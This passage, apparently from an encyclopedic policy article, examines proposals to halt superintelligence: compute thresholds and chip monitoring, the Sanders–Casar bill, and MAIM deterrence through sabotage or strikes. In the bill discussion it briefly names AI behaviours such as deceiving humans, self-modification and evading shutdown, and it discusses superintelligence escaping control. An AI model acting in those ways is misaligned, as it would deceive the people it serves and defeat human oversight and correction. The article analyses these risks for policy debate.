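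Limits on training are enough only if no existing AI is too dangerous to use. Once somebody has trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe, or do most of the work of AI research, states would also have to control what people run on their chips, which would require more intrusive inspections. This is the researchers' main argument against waiting. Limits on training may not be enough for much longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. AI that speeds up research cannot yet do it alone, but the agreement is supposed to take effect before either ability matters much.

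An AI can also give better answers by computing for longer during use, and a limit on training computation does not count this. Scher and colleagues see OpenAI's o-series models, which work this way, as an early sign that training computation may become a poorer guide to ability.

### Tracking the chips

Officials cannot see how many calculations a company has done, so they would monitor the chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or other chips with the same total computing power, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

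An H100 performs at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small company that kept within the limit could not realistically break the ban by itself. But it could pass 10²² unmonitored in about two weeks, which makes the lower threshold much harder to police.

Intelligence agencies and police would have to find the chips that people already own. They could use sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity consumption, surprise inspections and tip-offs. Tracking only new chips would be easier, and these will soon outnumber the old ones, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also don't think states could rely on owners to come forward, since China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

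Inspectors at each monitored site would first determine whether the chips were running an existing AI or training a new one. At first, they would need physical access. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later let them visit less often and permit more uses, but these devices are still in early development.

Letting the chips exist is a compromise, because it leaves other countries less time to step in if one breaks the agreement. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in a little over three weeks. If states instead scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning because they want people to keep the benefits of today's AI and doubt that governments would agree to anything harsher.

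### Why a fixed limit weakens

The same amount of calculation produces a better AI every year, because researchers find more efficient methods and better data. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which found that the calculation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP could match an AI that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier, or 9 × 10²⁴ two years earlier.

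If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after log 10 / log *r* years the limit permits what once took ten times the limit. That is about 2.1 years if *r* is 3, and about 1.3 years if *r* is 6.

The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the requirement halves every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. The table converts the ends of that range into yearly rates and adds the threefold and sixfold cases.

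| Yearly fall in the calculation needed | Time until the limit permits what once took ten times as much | What 10²⁴ FLOP can match after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halves every 14 months) | 3.9 years | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| 5.3-fold (halves every 5 months) | 1.4 years | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 8 × 10²⁷ |

The uncertainty is probably wider than this. Ho and colleagues studied how well language models predicted text between 2012 and 2023, and progress since then may have been faster or slower, especially in skills that text prediction measures badly. METR's finding about Anthropic concerns ability at tasks rather than efficiency, so it can't be used to calculate a new rate. But if AI doubled the speed of research into better methods, a threefold yearly fall in the computing power needed would become ninefold, and after just over a year the limit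 would have to be ten times lower to have the same effect.

Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. States could prepare for a steady decline in the computation needed, but they might learn of another jump only after somebody had used it.

They could lower the limit as methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² in a little over four years. The largest project allowed, even with approval, would then be the size of one that needs no permission at the start. The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor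 those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

### Limits on research

For this reason the agreement also restricts research into more efficient AI, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. If the restrictions halved the speed of progress, the computing power needed for a given capability would fall about 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, and the limit would take 4.2 years instead of 2.1 to weaken by a factor of ten. That is a small gain for a halt that may have to last decades. To keep the limit from weakening by more than a factor of ten over 24 years, states would have to slow progress to about 10% a year. A long ban therefore depends more on stopping research than on counting chips.

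The researchers think enforcement is manageable because few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Developers with permission to train medium-sized AIs would have to use methods from an approved list, so inspectors who found an unfamiliar method would know that somebody had done forbidden work. Research on narrow applications, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

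States have kept some research on nuclear and chemical weapons secret or illegal for decades, and the agreement draws on that experience. But building a bomb from a design still requires plutonium or enriched uranium, while anyone with enough ordinary AI chips can use a better training method. Forbidden research may also be hard to separate from permitted research, since a more efficient way to train a driving program might work for a general one. Scher and colleagues concede that the restrictions might have to be fairly broad within AI, and that a completely different way of building AI might need so few calculations that the agreement would be inadequate.

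### Two countries first

The agreement is meant to have worldwide membership, but the United States and China would start it and form its Executive Council. They could add others with enough power or influence over AI. A small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes, but it also leaves every other country under rules written by two governments.

Scher and colleagues argue that a coalition of this kind could prevent superintelligence even if some states refused to join. Developers of frontier AI need thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Members could stop selling chips and chip-making equipment to outsiders. Most governments would have good reasons to join, because members would offer them security and access to AI for permitted uses, and threaten sanctions if they stayed out. One careless developer can still endanger everyone (premise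 5), but the coalition does not need that developer's consent if it can stop them from getting the chips.

The plan works only as long as the supply of chips remains so concentrated. It also takes more than two countries, because most of the best AI chips come from factories in Taiwan that use machines from ASML, a Dutch company. The coalition would need help from both places, and it would have to deal with chips that outsiders bought before sales stopped.

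The halt would end once AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest several signs of this: alignment researchers would have solved problems successfully for years and agreed on which methods work, states would have strong controls on misuse, and any further development would take place in a single project under worldwide monitoring. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't want to count on it being enough. If leaders came to fear, before these conditions were met, that a secret project would succeed despite the agreement, they would have to weigh that danger against the danger of giving up the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

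The researchers acknowledged that people would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and investors and companies would lose money. They believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but in 2025 they saw no political will to do so. They therefore also described a phased version that begins with openness and confidence-building between governments.

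### A ban until it is safe, and a permanent one

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, the October 2025 open letter that Miotti cites, calls for a ban that would last until there was both scientific consensus and public support for lifting it. The letter is short and doesn't mention thresholds, inspectors or penalties, or specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. This vagueness makes it easier for people who disagree about the details to sign, but a legislature would have to settle those details.

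Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar filled in many of the details of a ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on 3 September 2026, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Some outlets, including MeriTalk in *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, gave 3 September as the date of introduction, but that day's press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming".

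The Act combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the upper limit in MIRI's agreement, so developers could still train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or release any that were not already public. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made safety rules. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, adds that companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The head of the department would adjust the threshold every year, which could keep it from weakening as a fixed threshold does.

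"Permanent" means only that the Act sets no conditions for lifting the ban. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Congress could reverse it by passing another law. Developers who convinced scientists and the public would have a claim to go ahead under the Statement's approach, but doing so would be illegal under the Act until Congress changed it.

Sanders's argument is closer to the Statement's than to an argument for a permanent ban. He said on 3 September that he wanted to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control". If people later learned to control a superintelligence fully, this reason for a ban would disappear, but the ban would remain. Even one of the bill's supporters, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said only that a ban would be a good change "for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen.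 Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Yampolskiy's argument that control will always fail eventually does support a ban without conditions.

### Whether the American bill covers today's AI

The Act defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

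The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had started with a broader version. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any AI that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably fit that description already. By 23 September, the sponsors described a system that "exceeds" people "across most domains", according to a press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

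The newer wording still doesn't specify which people a system has to outperform. An AI might beat the average adult at most written tests but lose to a good specialist in each subject. Some existing models may meet the definition if the standard is the average adult, but they probably don't if it is the best specialist. Using the best specialist would also bring the definition much closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

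The bill reaches today's AI more clearly by also forbidding anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason quotes the first of six, the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the list also includes deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* mentions unauthorised cyberattacks and evading shutdown commands.

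Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use, because its sponsors say current models can hack into computers and automate research. The objection seems right, since the rule would probably prohibit the hacking agents that OpenAI tested in July 2026 and any chatbot that deceives its users. The sponsors can reply that they mean to stop these abilities, as Casar said when he introduced the bill. But he also told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs. If most leading models have at least one listed ability, the precursor rule would apply much more broadly than the pause.

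Companies might keep their models by removing the forbidden abilities, under the new department's supervision. A workable law would have to allow this during the pause, when companies could not otherwise modify advanced systems. It would also have to include tests for whether a model has a forbidden ability, because "deceive humans" could describe a system that plots against its operators or one that bluffs well at poker.

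These questions are urgent because the penalties are severe. Company decision-makers and people working independently could go to prison for up to 20 years for recklessly violating certain rules, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent to break the law. Other employees could be barred from working in the industry for ten years. Courts could dissolve a company and seize its assets, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. But unlike most people who build nuclear weapons, AI developers often discover what they have made only after training it.

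Casar has since suggested a narrower law, saying in an interview released on 11 November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AIs design better AIs, might win some Republican votes. The current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. A narrower law would need a definition that distinguishes an AI writing its successor from a programmer asking an AI to fix a bug.

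### The British bill

The British bill that Perrigo reported on in September 2026 defines superintelligence partly by an ability to get round human authorities. This is similar to the second definition in the American Act.

This definition of superintelligence focuses on what people fear, so it would exclude a program that is merely brilliant at chemistry. But the authorities would have to detect an AI's ability to rebel without giving it a real chance to do so, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such a test can be trusted. Inspectors could count chips much more easily than they could measure that ability.

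A British ban would matter mainly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. It would not stop American or Chinese companies from developing superhuman AI in their own countries, though it might make it easier for other governments to adopt similar bans.

### Where governments stand

The American administration opposes the idea. In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He wanted officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, so he may not have been endorsing machines that outperform everyone at everything. But he also rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

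The US government's AI orders and plans do not come close to a halt. Executive Order 14409 provides for some national security measures but rules out compulsory licences for new models. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions a June order that set up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, and Trump's plan for an "AI Force" and an AI czar.

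The elections of 3 November gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original sponsors, asked her party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda. Both bills were still in committee after the election and lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If both houses then passed one, Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override the veto.

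Not all Democrats want a ban, either. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, has announced a plan to regulate AI, and Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Voters also didn't choose a ban in November. Landes counts about 45 local ballot measures on data centres and says about 33 restrictive ones passed, but attributes the measures mostly to worries about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services.

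China's agreement matters as much as that of the United States. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits on AI with him, including a ban on superintelligence. That week Trump described AI as a race that the United States was leading "by a lot" and would keep leading. The inspections Khanna proposed are more modest than a ban, but they would be a natural first stage of MIRI's agreement, since neither government could rely on a halt without a way to check the other.

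### Evasion and rivals

How easily a cheater could evade a ban depends on how many chips the project needs. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days takes about 23,000 H100s running at half their peak speed. They would cost over $700 million at 2025 prices and use as much electricity as a town, so intelligence agencies would have a good chance of noticing. If the run needed only 10²⁴ FLOP, about 230 chips costing $7 million or so could finish it in the same time. A cheater could spread these over fifteen sites, with no more than 16 chips at each, and connect them over the internet, although that would slow the training.

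Supporters can answer that the limit in MIRI's agreement has a wide margin. A secret training run slightly over 10²⁴ FLOP would produce an AI weaker than many in use today, so inspectors would only have to catch the much larger projects that might lead to superintelligence. This is a good answer in the early years, but at a threefold yearly rate of improvement, the cheat with 230 chips could match a 10²⁶ FLOP project after a little over four years. The agreement would then depend on the research limits having worked.

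The complaint that a ban would favour rivals is strongest when one country stops alone. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He replied, according to Roll Call, that letting companies set their own limits "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair argument for regulating them, but it doesn't answer the worry about China. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The pause would then gain little time and might leave the final steps to somebody less careful.

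The Act tells the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. A pause might make an American offer to China more believable, or it might give away something negotiators could have traded. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, supports an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, but he did not endorse the Act and asked for a more measured approach.

MIRI's agreement avoids most of this difficulty because both countries would stop together. The United States would still give up more because it is ahead. Giving up that lead would be a loss only if the leader could use a superintelligence safely, without it escaping everyone's control. The two governments therefore need to agree that winning the race is dangerous, but they do not need to trust each other's intentions.

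Another objection is that inspectors who track chips and researchers could become tools of repression. Scher and colleagues accept some of this risk but argue that it would be greater without a ban, since perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up with unrivalled power. This argument assumes that those people could control the AI they had built. Someone who thinks nobody could control it has to justify the inspections by the danger of extinction alone. Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards such as openness, narrow legal powers and joint control by several countries.

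Inspections can also reveal a violation without stopping it. If a government openly expelled the inspectors and began training a larger AI, the coalition would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, Scher and colleagues would let coalition members disrupt the project by other means.

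## Enforcement by war and deterrence

Those other means could include bombing. Step 7 of the argument is that states must back a ban with force, and its strongest version rests on self-defence. If one superintelligence anywhere would kill everyone, a government that lets a violator finish building it accepts the death of its own citizens. It couldn't punish the violator afterwards, because everyone would be dead. On this view, states should be ready to destroy the project if gentler measures fail, and should announce this early enough to deter anyone from starting one.

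The danger alone doesn't justify an attack. The attackers must also be right about what the facility is for, the attack must stop the project rather than just move it somewhere harder to reach, and the war that follows must be less bad than the risk the attack removes.

### What Yudkowsky endorses

Eliezer Yudkowsky brought this argument to a wide audience in March 2023 with a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, with no exception for militaries. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, other countries should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

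In an online discussion of the article, a reader objected that this goes considerably beyond an enforceable treaty, because it threatens countries that never signed. That is a fair reading, since treaties normally bind only their members, and the UN Charter forbids states to attack one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Yudkowsky would have to argue self-defence, which would convince only people who think the danger is about as great and as near as he does.

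Yudkowsky and Soares are more cautious in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They write that military force "may be required" if a state presses ahead despite international pressure. They think saving humanity would justify limited military action, or even a war if the violator escalated. But they expect the use of force to be rare, since a government that understood the threat would want to join the ban and help enforce it.

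Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that a ban on superintelligence should be enforced the way tax law is, with force that is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". People who don't pay their taxes may eventually face armed police, but they know this in advance and can avoid it by paying. Yudkowsky therefore wants governments to state the threat bluntly. He mentions a historical view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he took polite British warnings as conciliatory.

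He rejects violence by individuals. He wrote the essay after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He argues that, morality aside, such attacks cannot stop AI. If a company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it had wanted. If a researcher died before making a discovery, someone else would make a different one a few months later, and progress would continue. He argues that stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

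He also rejects nuclear strikes on data centres, because a conventional missile would be enough and the taboo on using nuclear weapons first is worth keeping. His policy still carries a nuclear risk. He imagines that North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He thinks the United States and China should tell it to shut the site down or they will destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but thinks the fear of one should not stop the two countries.

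One commenter on the essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that states always provide it, since many make exceptions to their own rules. This problem is worse between countries than within them, because no court could overrule the governments that ordered the strike, whereas a taxpayer can appeal to one.

North Korea is also a convenient example because it is small and poor, and both the United States and China would oppose it. Those two countries are the closest to building a superintelligence, and neither could give the other the same ultimatum without risking a war between two large nuclear powers.

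### A game with two states

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a well-informed government would not want to build a superintelligence. A simple game can show that this is true only in some circumstances. States A and B each choose whether to build a superintelligence. Each scores 0 if neither builds and −100 if everyone dies.

Suppose two governments, A and B, both believe that any superintelligence would kill everyone. If B refrains, A scores 0 by refraining and −100 by building. If B builds, A scores −100 whatever it does. A can never gain by building, and neither can B, so both can refrain without either threatening the other.

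Now suppose both governments believe that building has a 95% chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, a view that Yudkowsky and Soares admit would tempt a reckless state. Using invented numbers, let dominating the other state score 20 points and being dominated score −60. If both states build, assume that their AIs fail independently and that, if neither fails, each state has an even chance of dominating the other. A state that builds alone can expect 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100, or 14 points. The table gives A's score first.

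| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −62, 14 |
| A builds | 14, −62 | −28, −28 |

A does better by building, whether or not B builds, and the same is true of B. Both therefore build and score −28, although both would score 0 if neither built. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. The states can escape it only if something, such as a threat, changes the scores.

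Two governments don't have to be certain of disaster to refrain from building a superintelligence. If both put the chance that it kills everyone above one in six, neither gains by building alone. If both put it above one half, neither gains by building even if the other does. Between those figures, each prefers to refrain if the other refrains but to build if the other builds. Reliable inspections might then be enough to keep both from building, because each government only needs to know that the other has not started.

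The most important case for enforcement is one in which A believes that building kills everyone, while B still believes it has a 95% chance of success. A refrains, but B expects to gain 14 points by building, so A has to deter B. Let *s* be the chance that A's attack stops B's project, and *c* the number of points B loses when it does. B refrains only if its expected loss, *sc*, is greater than its expected gain, 14(1 − *s*).

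If a successful attack leaves B no worse off than if B had never started building, *c* is 0, and B will build unless the attack is certain to succeed. If *c* is 14, the attack needs a better than even chance of success to deter B. If *c* is 42, a chance of just over 25% is enough, but that means threatening B with something two-fifths as bad as extinction.

Enforcement is hardest against governments that dispute premise 2, that nobody can keep control of a superintelligence, because they expect to gain the most by building one. Governments that accept the premise don't need to be threatened. Persuading a government to take the risk more seriously can therefore stop it from building a superintelligence, as a threat might, but without the danger of war.

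### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang proposed a kind of deterrence for states that don't agree about control. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

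A rival that built a superintelligence could use it to dominate everyone else if it kept control, or get everyone killed if it lost control. Other states have a reason to stop the project either way, so MAIM does not depend on premise 2. A government that is sure people can control a superintelligence has the most reason to fear that a rival will build one first.

The threatened attacks form a ladder, so that a rival can back down before they get worse:

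1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Saboteurs secretly interfere with the project, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
3. Hackers attack it openly.
4. Armed forces strike the data centres.
5. States threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI, or begin wider hostilities.

For the threat of attack to deter a rival, states must be able to see the rival's project and reach it. The rival must know roughly which activities would provoke an attack and believe that the threat is real. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in his article on MAIM that each side must be confident that the other takes superintelligence seriously, because a state won't expect its rival to risk war over something the rival regards as science fiction.

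Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, defend the plan in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that today's projects are easy to attack because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is also lax, and the supply of the best chips is fragile. They propose drawing a red line at an *intelligence recursion*, in which many AIs design the next generation without human help.

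Unlike a ban, MAIM in its simplest form needs no treaty, and it lets states keep developing AI as long as they stay behind the red line. Hendrycks and Khoja also want it to last only some years, until states can agree on a more stable, verifiable arrangement. They doubt that rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations, so they see deterrence as a path towards an agreement.

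MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, because states strike before the rival succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that the victim does not need to know who sabotaged it. But they also want states to use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, which is difficult if the damage looks like an accident or nobody knows who caused it.

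Three researchers at RAND, an American research institute, criticised the plan within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND researchers called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the aggressive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Yudkowsky needs the same justification, but a government that fears only conquest can also use it. A country that expects sabotage may claim self-defence too, by saying that it has to build first.

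### Whether states can see a violation

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would often misjudge a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage its data centres, even though China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. American spies might also miss a new method that needs fewer chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors.

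A spy who can see a rival's progress can often steal its methods too, so the rival has reason to treat monitoring as theft. Arnold adds that a country might spread false information to make its progress look slower.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these problems come from the race itself. States that cannot see one another's projects will be nervous whether or not anyone has proposed MAIM, and MAIM at least encourages them to talk and open their sites to inspection. That is a good reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that the deterrent would work, because a government cannot punish a violation it has not noticed.

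David Abecassis, one of Scher's co-authors on the draft agreement, raises a related difficulty in *Refining MAIM* (2025), which MIRI published as his personal view. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. But states may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. They could solve this problem by threatening other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but Abecassis thinks that such blackmail would be unprecedented and that states would have reason to resist it.

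He also doubts that the red line is clear enough. AI already helps with AI research, and its share of the work will probably grow smoothly. A company could move towards full automation in steps so small that no single step seemed worth a war. If the last stage took only days or weeks, a rival might not have time to react.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the last stage would take months to years in most projections. They also say that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks on the country's infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone would notice if the grid failed, but a company could automate its research without outsiders seeing any change.

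### Whether sabotage would be enough

Even if states detect a forbidden project, they may only be able to slow it. Abecassis points out that developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to the last sound copy after an attack. He notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have damaged. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, teams playing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides but stopped neither, though he admits that the sample is small.

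RAND's researchers found a similar weakness. A state that obeys the threat has to halt its project, which is about as bad for it as losing the project to sabotage, so it may as well continue. In the game above, this is the case where *c* is 0 and only an attack that is certain to succeed can deter.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to build superhuman AI. That state would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, which would slow its research, and it might avoid the riskiest methods to avoid provoking the worst attacks. These effects help if the aim is to keep rivals roughly equal, but they are much less useful to an advocate of a ban, who needs the project to stop.

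A state could also put its chips in hardened underground sites or spread the training over many places. Delaney answers in a December 2025 review, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, that computing power is still very concentrated, and that a rival might catch up during the time it would take to protect it. Mowshowitz expects sabotage to become harder anyway, as AIs take over more of the work and check it for errors.

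MAIM works best if states leave their data centres exposed. Delaney lists policies for people who favour it, including building the centres in remote places and not giving them the strongest possible cybersecurity. But weaker security would also make it easier for criminals and terrorists to steal a dangerous model, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to prevent.

Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Both are easier to watch and to attack, but the earlier line would require people to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. A deterrent of this kind would be close to the ban that MIRI wants, with sabotage as the penalty.

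### Escalation and early attack

If sabotage only delays a project, a state that wants to deter a rival has to threaten something worse. Abecassis distinguishes between *denial*, which makes the forbidden project likely to fail, and *punishment*, which makes the rival regret the project even if it succeeds. Punishment can make up for weak sabotage, as larger values of *c* do in the game, but it brings the two states closer to war.

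Delaney describes how far China might go to stop an American superintelligence. China could begin with cyberattacks and secret sabotage of power lines. It could then murder leading researchers, fire conventional missiles at data centres, and finally use nuclear weapons, perhaps exploding one high above the United States to destroy electronics. He thinks the later steps are much less likely than the early ones. Mowshowitz doubts that a state could fire missiles at many data centres without starting a full-scale war.

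Hendrycks and Khoja think that states would be tempted to attack a rival's superintelligence project anyway, and that it is safer if both sides know the steps of escalation in advance. This would reduce surprises, but a government might still escalate further if its early attacks failed.

Fear of sabotage could also make states attack sooner. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to strike if it believes a superintelligence is near, and so decides to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. They blame the AI race for this risk too.

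*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* makes the bolder claim that MAIM does not lead to a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. In the simple game, it can lead to one if the threat is credible and *s* and *c* are large enough. But real governments would have to guess both numbers, and two governments that guess differently could accidentally start the war that each was trying to prevent.

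It is also possible that no country will act. Wildeford (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*) and Delaney doubt that the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since their AI is probably only months apart. A country that expects to catch up has little reason to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

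Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops a superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together these give about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. These are one person's judgements, and six months is far less than the decades that MIRI wants.

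### Making defeat less frightening

Some researchers would rather reduce the fear that drives the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to become more resilient and better able to counter AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who leads or how fast the technology advances. Michael Mazarr, one of RAND's original critics of MAIM, warns in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars. He favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats.

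In the game, if better defences meant that a state lost 20 points instead of 60 by being dominated, it would join a race only if it put the risk of extinction below 20%, rather than 50%. A government that thought the risk was 30% would then stay out of the race even if its rival built superhuman AI.

Promises might reduce the fear too. Delaney says the United States could require its AIs to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a new AI without this rule. He suspects the United States would not want to restrict itself so tightly. If premise 2 is true, neither promises nor better defences against a rival's army would protect anyone from a superintelligence that had escaped its owner.

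### The nuclear precedent

Advocates of enforcement point to the limited spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Yudkowsky notes that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building a bomb. Instead, the United States and the Soviet Union, which hated each other, cooperated on much of the effort to stop the weapons from spreading because both feared nuclear war.

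Force played a small part in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, and its results were mixed. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then secretly began a larger programme to enrich uranium, which ended only after it lost the Gulf War of 1991 and had to admit inspectors. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a ban. In the weeks after the strike, American officials' estimates of how long it had delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years.

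Strikes like these can delay a violator, but they may need to be repeated or followed by inspections. An attack on a data centre could set the violator back for longer than an attack on a reactor if it could not buy new chips, but for less time if it kept copies of its software elsewhere.

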